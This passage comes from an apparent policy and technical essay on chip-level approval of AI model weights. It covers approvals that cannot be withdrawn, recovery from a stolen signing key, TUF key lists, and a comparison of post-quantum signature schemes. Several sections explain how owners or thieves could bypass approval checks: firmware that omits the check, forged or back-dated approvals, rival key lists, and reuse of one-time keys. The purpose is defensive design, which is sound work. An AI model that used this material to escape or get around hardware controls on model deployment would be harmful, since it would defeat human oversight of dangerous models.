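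As with any permanent approval, nobody could then withdraw a model that later proved dangerous, and the approvers could not force owners to repair a flaw. Aarne and Petrie offer a partial solution: chips that hold advanced models would not pass them to any chip without recent firmware. This limits where new models can go but does nothing about a model already on a chip.

Permanent approvals make most sense for small, older models that people have already copied widely. The signer gives up little by promising never to withdraw them, since anyone with an ordinary computer could run the models anyway. For a new frontier model, a guaranteed notice period seems safer. The signer could, for example, promise a hospital two years' warning before any non-emergency withdrawal, and publish beforehand what counts as an emergency.

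### Copies on chips that make no check

Withdrawing an approval affects only chips that check for withdrawals. Accelerators sold before the rule, gaming graphics cards and chips from countries outside the system would still run the weights. Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of computing power outside any such system. They also note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, whereas training one in secret would take many devices.

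Encryption would help with models that have never left protected hardware. If a key broker like WCM's released the decryption key only for short periods, ending the releases would also make the stored files useless. But if someone stole the developer's unencrypted copy even once, encryption could never again protect that model.

Once a model's weights are openly published, withdrawing its approval mostly affects people who would have stopped using it if asked. A hospital or cloud company with compliant chips would lose the model, but a criminal with a few older cards could keep running it. Before approving a model, evaluators therefore need to establish whether its developer intends to publish the weights. An approval can be provisional if the model stays on compliant chips, but once the weights are public, the signer can no longer take the model away from the people it has most reason to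 worry about.

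## Replacing a stolen key or a broken algorithm

A chip acts on a withdrawal only if it trusts the key that signed the withdrawal. The root key can certify a replacement for a stolen working key, but no higher key can certify a replacement for the root key, which is the chip's trust anchor. If a chip accepted any new anchor signed with the old one, a thief who held the old key could install an anchor too, but if it accepted no new anchor, it would keep accepting the thief's signatures for the rest of its life.

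### MSI's leaked Boot Guard keys

Intel Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a PC runs. The PC maker burns a hash of its root public key into fuses in the chipset, and nobody can reset them. The matching private key signs a file that contains the hash of a second key, and the second key signs the hash of the first block of firmware.

In March 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese PC maker, and demanded $4 million. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023) reports that the group began publishing the stolen data when it did not get the money. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. Anyone who downloaded the Boot Guard keys could sign altered firmware that the affected PCs would accept.

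MSI could not fix this by switching to new root keys, because the chipsets accept only the key whose hash is in their fuses. To release updates for those products, MSI would have to keep using keys that outsiders also held. Binarly says that revoking such a key can take years, or may be impossible by design.

One security executive told Dark Reading that the danger was relatively low because exploiting the keys takes several steps, and Binarly found no malicious code in the firmware on MSI's website. But an attacker who targets PCs usually has to get into someone else's machine, whereas the owner of an AI chip already has the chip and may want firmware that leaves out the approval check.

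Remote attestation would limit the damage a little, because a chip with an intact device key would report firmware that the regulator did not recognise. But the regulator could not stop the chip, and would get no warning if the owner sent no reports.

Such leaks are not rare. Binarly found Intel and Supermicro devices that relied on a Boot Guard key from a 2022 leak involving Lenovo. A 2025 UEFI DevCon talk described a possible leak from Clevo, another PC maker. Anyone designing a chip to last ten years should assume a thief may get the fused key in that time.

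### Spare keys, key lists and counters

The simplest preparation is to install spare keys at the factory. NXP's i.MX processors, which many industrial devices use, can hold a single fused hash that covers four root public keys, and the manufacturer can later disable three of them by blowing more fuses. The four matching private keys have to be stored in different places so that a thief can't copy them all in one break-in.

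A spare key helps only if the chip is told to stop accepting the old one. An operator who benefits from the thief's approvals will not deliver that message. The signer can bundle the message with something the operator wants, such as approvals for new models, or the chip can require a new statement every few months of which keys are current.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a free design for secure software updates, which Sigstore uses to distribute its own trusted keys. A TUF root file lists the public keys for each role, the number of signatures each role needs, a version number and an expiry date. Changing the keys requires a new version of the file, which is valid only if enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys sign it.

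Suppose version 7 of the key list names five root keys and requires three signatures, and a thief copies two of the keys. The owners write version 8 with two replacements. They sign it with at least three of the five old keys, to show that the change comes from the existing owners, and with at least three of the five keys on the new list, to show that the new list works and a typing error has not locked everyone out. The three keys the thief did not copy can provide both sets of signatures. A chip that has sat in a warehouse since version 5 must check versions 6, 7 and 8 in order.

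A thief who copies three of the five keys can write a rival version 8 of the list. Both versions will have enough valid signatures, and the chip will keep whichever one the operator delivers first. The owners would then need a way to replace the list that does not depend on any of the five keys, such as a spare key in the fuses.

After any change, the chip must also reject the old list and any firmware that contains the old key. It can do this with a counter made of fuses, where each blown fuse raises the lowest acceptable version by one. A row of 64 fuses allows one increase a month for five years and four months. The counter does not stop a thief who holds the firmware key, because the thief can sign new firmware with a higher version number.

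Retiring keys on a schedule limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft, and it makes everyone practise replacing keys. Mozilla's *Root CA Lifecycles* says that Firefox stops trusting a root key for websites once the key is more than 15 years old. Mozilla removed that trust from 14 older roots in 2026, and the schedule lists 19 more for April 2027. Mozilla allows 15 years because a new root takes two or three years to get into the main trust lists and moving from the old one takes more time, leaving about ten years of use. Without the rule, Mozilla says, some roots could still be in use after 25 years.

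Replacing a trust anchor can require years of overlap between old and new. Cloudflare says the certificate authority DigiCert began issuing certificates from its newer roots in 2020 and announced the retirement of the old ones in 2023, and that browsers stopped trusting the old ones on 15 April 2026. A chip maker planning to retire an anchor in 2036 might therefore want to install its successor by 2030. Chips made before then would have to receive the successor in an update or carry it as a spare from the start.

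### Planned changes to the internet's root key

ICANN first planned to replace the internet's root key in October 2017. Resolvers, the servers that look up website addresses for users, hold this key as a trust anchor. Many update it automatically, adding a new key to their anchors once they have detected it, signed with the current key, for 30 days.

*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains why ICANN postponed the change for a year. Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, and some of them listed only the old one. The reports were unreliable, since others listed keys that the root zone had never used. During that year, ICANN contacted software developers and resolver operators who had not updated.

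The change on 11 October 2018 went well. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found no major problems for users. According to APNIC Labs, ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages possibly connected to the change. It is hard to know whether the delay prevented more outages.

The next replacement took much longer than planned. ICANN had intended to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted its ceremonies. In 2023 staff generated a successor but had to abandon it because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs that protected it. They generated another in 2024 on a different make of HSM. The 2017 key stayed in service until October 2026, eight years after it took over, although APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the intended lifetime as about five years.

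The switch to a new root-zone key on 11 October 2026 caused isolated failures. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu that could no longer look up signed domains, and an ASUS router whose firmware knew only the old key. Old keys are also slow to remove. Wessels and Arends report that in July 2026 about 3.5 per cent of the resolvers that send reports still trusted the original 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

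The 30-day wait also protects against theft, because if a thief uses a stolen key to sign a new one, the owner has a month to notice and object. This works because a resolver on the open internet will normally also see the genuine keys. An operator who controls every message entering an isolated data centre could show a chip only the thief's key for 30 days. Chips would therefore need a rule like TUF's, which requires several of the old keys to sign any change, so that one stolen key is not enough.

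### The 2026 expiry of Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's 2011 certificates for Secure Boot expired in 2026. The certificate for changing the key lists on PCs and the one for other companies' boot software, including Linux shims, expired in June. The certificate for the Windows boot loader expired in October. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023.

PCs kept working after those dates because their firmware generally ignores the expiry dates on boot certificates. A PC without the new certificates would start normally and its owner would see nothing wrong, but Microsoft had warned that it would miss later security fixes for the boot process, including new entries on the list of forbidden software.

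Microsoft needed PC makers' help to put the new certificates on old PCs. It could add a new boot certificate using its own key for changing the lists, but that key was expiring too. A PC accepts a replacement key only if it is signed with the platform key, which the PC's maker normally holds. Microsoft therefore had to collect signatures from PC makers, including for models they no longer sold. A maker that had closed or lost its key could not provide one. A regulator whose anchor could change only with the chip maker's signature would have the same problem with every chip maker that left the market.

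### Recovering from a stolen approval key

Suppose chips trust an authority's root key, which certifies a new working key each January. The authority has approved 100 models and renews each approval every six months, so it signs about 200 approvals a year. The working key for 2028 signs through December, and its certificate is valid until 30 June 2029 so that the last approvals can run their full term. Chips also require proof that each approval is in a public log, whose root several governments have dated and co-signed.

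On 1 March 2028 staff inspect a backup of the working key and find its sealed bag intact. On 12 April an employee comparing the log with the evaluation files finds an approval that nobody at the authority made. Staff check the safe and find the bag open. The thief could have copied the key at any time in those six weeks.

The authority first asks the governments that co-sign the log to refuse further entries signed with the stolen key. Within a few days it holds an extra ceremony, where staff generate a new working key and use the root key to sign a certificate for it. They also use the root key to sign a notice that chips may accept the old key only on approvals logged by 1 March.

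About 77 of the 100 approvals then remain valid without any action by their operators, because the proofs issued with the approvals show they were logged before the cut-off. The other 23 are genuine approvals logged during the six weeks. Officials check them against the evaluation files and sign them again with the new key. At ten minutes each, that takes just under four hours, and no model needs a second evaluation.

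Without the log, the thief can sign a dangerous model in April and date the approval to February, and no chip can detect the false date. The authority then has to reject everything the 2028 key signed, including the approvals of about 56 of the 100 models, and sign new approvals for those models. The other 44 approvals remain valid because the previous year's key signed them. The new approvals must reach every affected operator before the notice takes effect, or legitimate models will stop. Operators will ask for more time, but any delay also keeps the thief's approvals valid.

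| | With a dated, co-signed log | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that survive | 77 | 44 |
| Approvals to sign again | 23 | 56 |
| Latest date on which a chip that never received the notice accepts a false approval | 12 October 2028 | 30 June 2029 |

The dates in the last row assume that chips refuse any approval that lasts more than six months or outlasts its signer's certificate. With the log, the thief can add no approvals after 12 April, so the last false one expires by 12 October. Without the log, the thief can keep signing until the certificate expires.

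Recovery requires this little re-signing only because the authority knows when the key was safe. Microsoft never established how the 2023 hackers got its key. If the authority could not date the theft, it would have to move the cut-off back to 1 January, when the key came into use, and re-sign about 56 approvals even with the log. If it had used one key for five years, it would have to re-sign all 100.

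### When the algorithm fails

If someone breaks a signature algorithm, they can forge signatures for every key that uses it, as if all those keys had been stolen at once. Spare keys and multiple-signature requirements don't help if they rely on the same algorithm. The co-signed dates on a log also become unreliable if the co-signers used that algorithm. The log's hash tree would still be sound, so a chip that stored a log root before the break could still check older approvals against that root.

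RSA, the algorithm behind many existing trust anchors, has been weakening for decades. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds them can work out the private key. The public record for factoring such a product had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with an AI coding agent on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. Weis published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

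These numbers are still much shorter than the 2048-bit keys that most systems now use. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about 2^74 steps. The usual estimate for a 2048-bit key is 112 bits, which means about 275 billion times as much work.

A better method could make those estimates worthless, and several appeared in 2026. *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (Slashdot, 2026) covers a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two more advances, which leave 2048-bit keys secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see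 no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which can resist quantum computers, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The weaknesses do not affect NIST's published post-quantum standards, so they probably lie in older schemes such as RSA and elliptic curves. Ed25519 and FROST both use elliptic curves, so they now look like poor choices for a key that must last as long as a chip. ICANN may also have to change its plans, because a large quantum computer could break both RSA and ECDSA, another elliptic-curve scheme. Domain Brief reports that the next root key, due in 2027, will use ECDSA and that RSA will be retired by 2029.

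Old software can keep trusting a root key decades after the key's algorithm is broken. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, searched archived browser installers and found a 512-bit root key from a defunct Canadian CA in a 1999 version of Netscape. McPherrin factored it with free software on a desktop computer. Netscape had removed the key in 2002, but a surviving copy of the 1999 browser would still trust it. That browser is no longer used for banking, but an old accelerator might still be useful to someone who wants to hide weights.

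### Choosing signatures for the life of a chip

New schemes carry a different risk, because fewer people have tried to break them. HAWK, a candidate for a NIST post-quantum signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. One researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours of computation, for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Ivezic. No users were affected, since nobody had deployed HAWK, but a chip maker that had fused HAWK keys into its products could not have removed them.

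ML-DSA, which NIST has already standardised, also relies on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the family of lattice problems behind it. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called CIRG, says that against ML-DSA itself the attack needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are far out of reach. But larger keys now add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, and CIRG expects improvements to the attack. It still recommends adopting ML-DSA, at the highest security level each application can support.

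The security of hash-based signatures depends only on a hash function, not on lattices, and the approval scheme already depends on a hash function to identify the weights. If SHA-256 failed, an attacker might be able to make dangerous weights that matched an approved hash, and no signature could prevent it. A hash-based anchor therefore adds almost no new way for the system to fail.

The main options, with typical sizes at a high security level, are:

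| Scheme | Based on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-256s | Hashes | 64 | 29,792 | 2^64 |
| LMS, tree of height 10 | Hashes | 56 | 1,452 | 1,024 |
| XMSS, tree of height 10 | Hashes | 68 | 2,500 | 1,024 |

LMS and XMSS combine many one-time keys in a hash tree, and the root of the tree is the public key. In this version of LMS, each one-time key consists of 34 secret numbers. The signer hashes each number 255 times in a row to form a chain, and the final values determine the public key. To sign a message, the signer splits its hash into 32 numbers between 0 and 255 and reveals the value that many steps along each corresponding chain. A verifier hashes each revealed value to the end of its chain and checks the results against the public key. Because the hash can't be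 reversed, an attacker can only move forward along a chain. The last two chains hold a checksum that falls when any of the 32 numbers rises, so an attacker who moved some chains forward would have to move a checksum chain back.

That protection holds for only one signature. If the signer uses the same one-time key for two different approvals, an attacker can take the earlier of the two revealed values in every chain, including the checksum's. The attacker then searches for a third approval whose numbers all lie at or beyond those points. By a rough calculation, that takes tens to hundreds of billions of attempts, which a graphics card could make in minutes.

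The signer must therefore keep track of every one-time key it has used, and ordinary backups make this hard. If an HSM fails after its 40th signature and staff restore a backup made after the 30th, the restored module will reuse ten keys. Two sites with copies of the same key, as ICANN has for its root key, could also both sign with one-time key 41. To prevent this reuse, NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS forbid modules to export private keys. Each site can instead generate its own one-time keys under a shared public root, but if an HSM fails, its unused keys are lost.

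Stateful hash-based signatures suit firmware keys, because a maker that released one update a month for ten years would need only 120 signatures. An approval key limited to 1,024 signatures would run out in about five years if it signed 200 times a year, and in under three if it signed a daily revocation list. SLH-DSA doesn't require the signer to track which one-time keys have been used. Its signatures are much larger and slower to make, but 30 kilobytes is negligible next to a terabyte of weights, and an extra second or two at the HSM doesn't matter in a signing ceremony.

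ML-DSA fits better than hash-based signatures where governments want to share a single key, since cryptographers have already submitted threshold versions of it to NIST. Hash-based signatures are much harder to produce jointly, so each approver would probably have to sign separately.

A chip can also require signatures from two unrelated algorithms, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, on every approval, so that a forger would have to break both. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If researchers broke ML-DSA, the SLH-DSA signature would still protect the chips while the signer installed a replacement for ML-DSA. The chip must require both signatures, because a chip that accepted either would be only as strong as the weaker algorithm. The signer also has twice as many keys to keep, and losing either one would block new approvals, so each needs its own spare.
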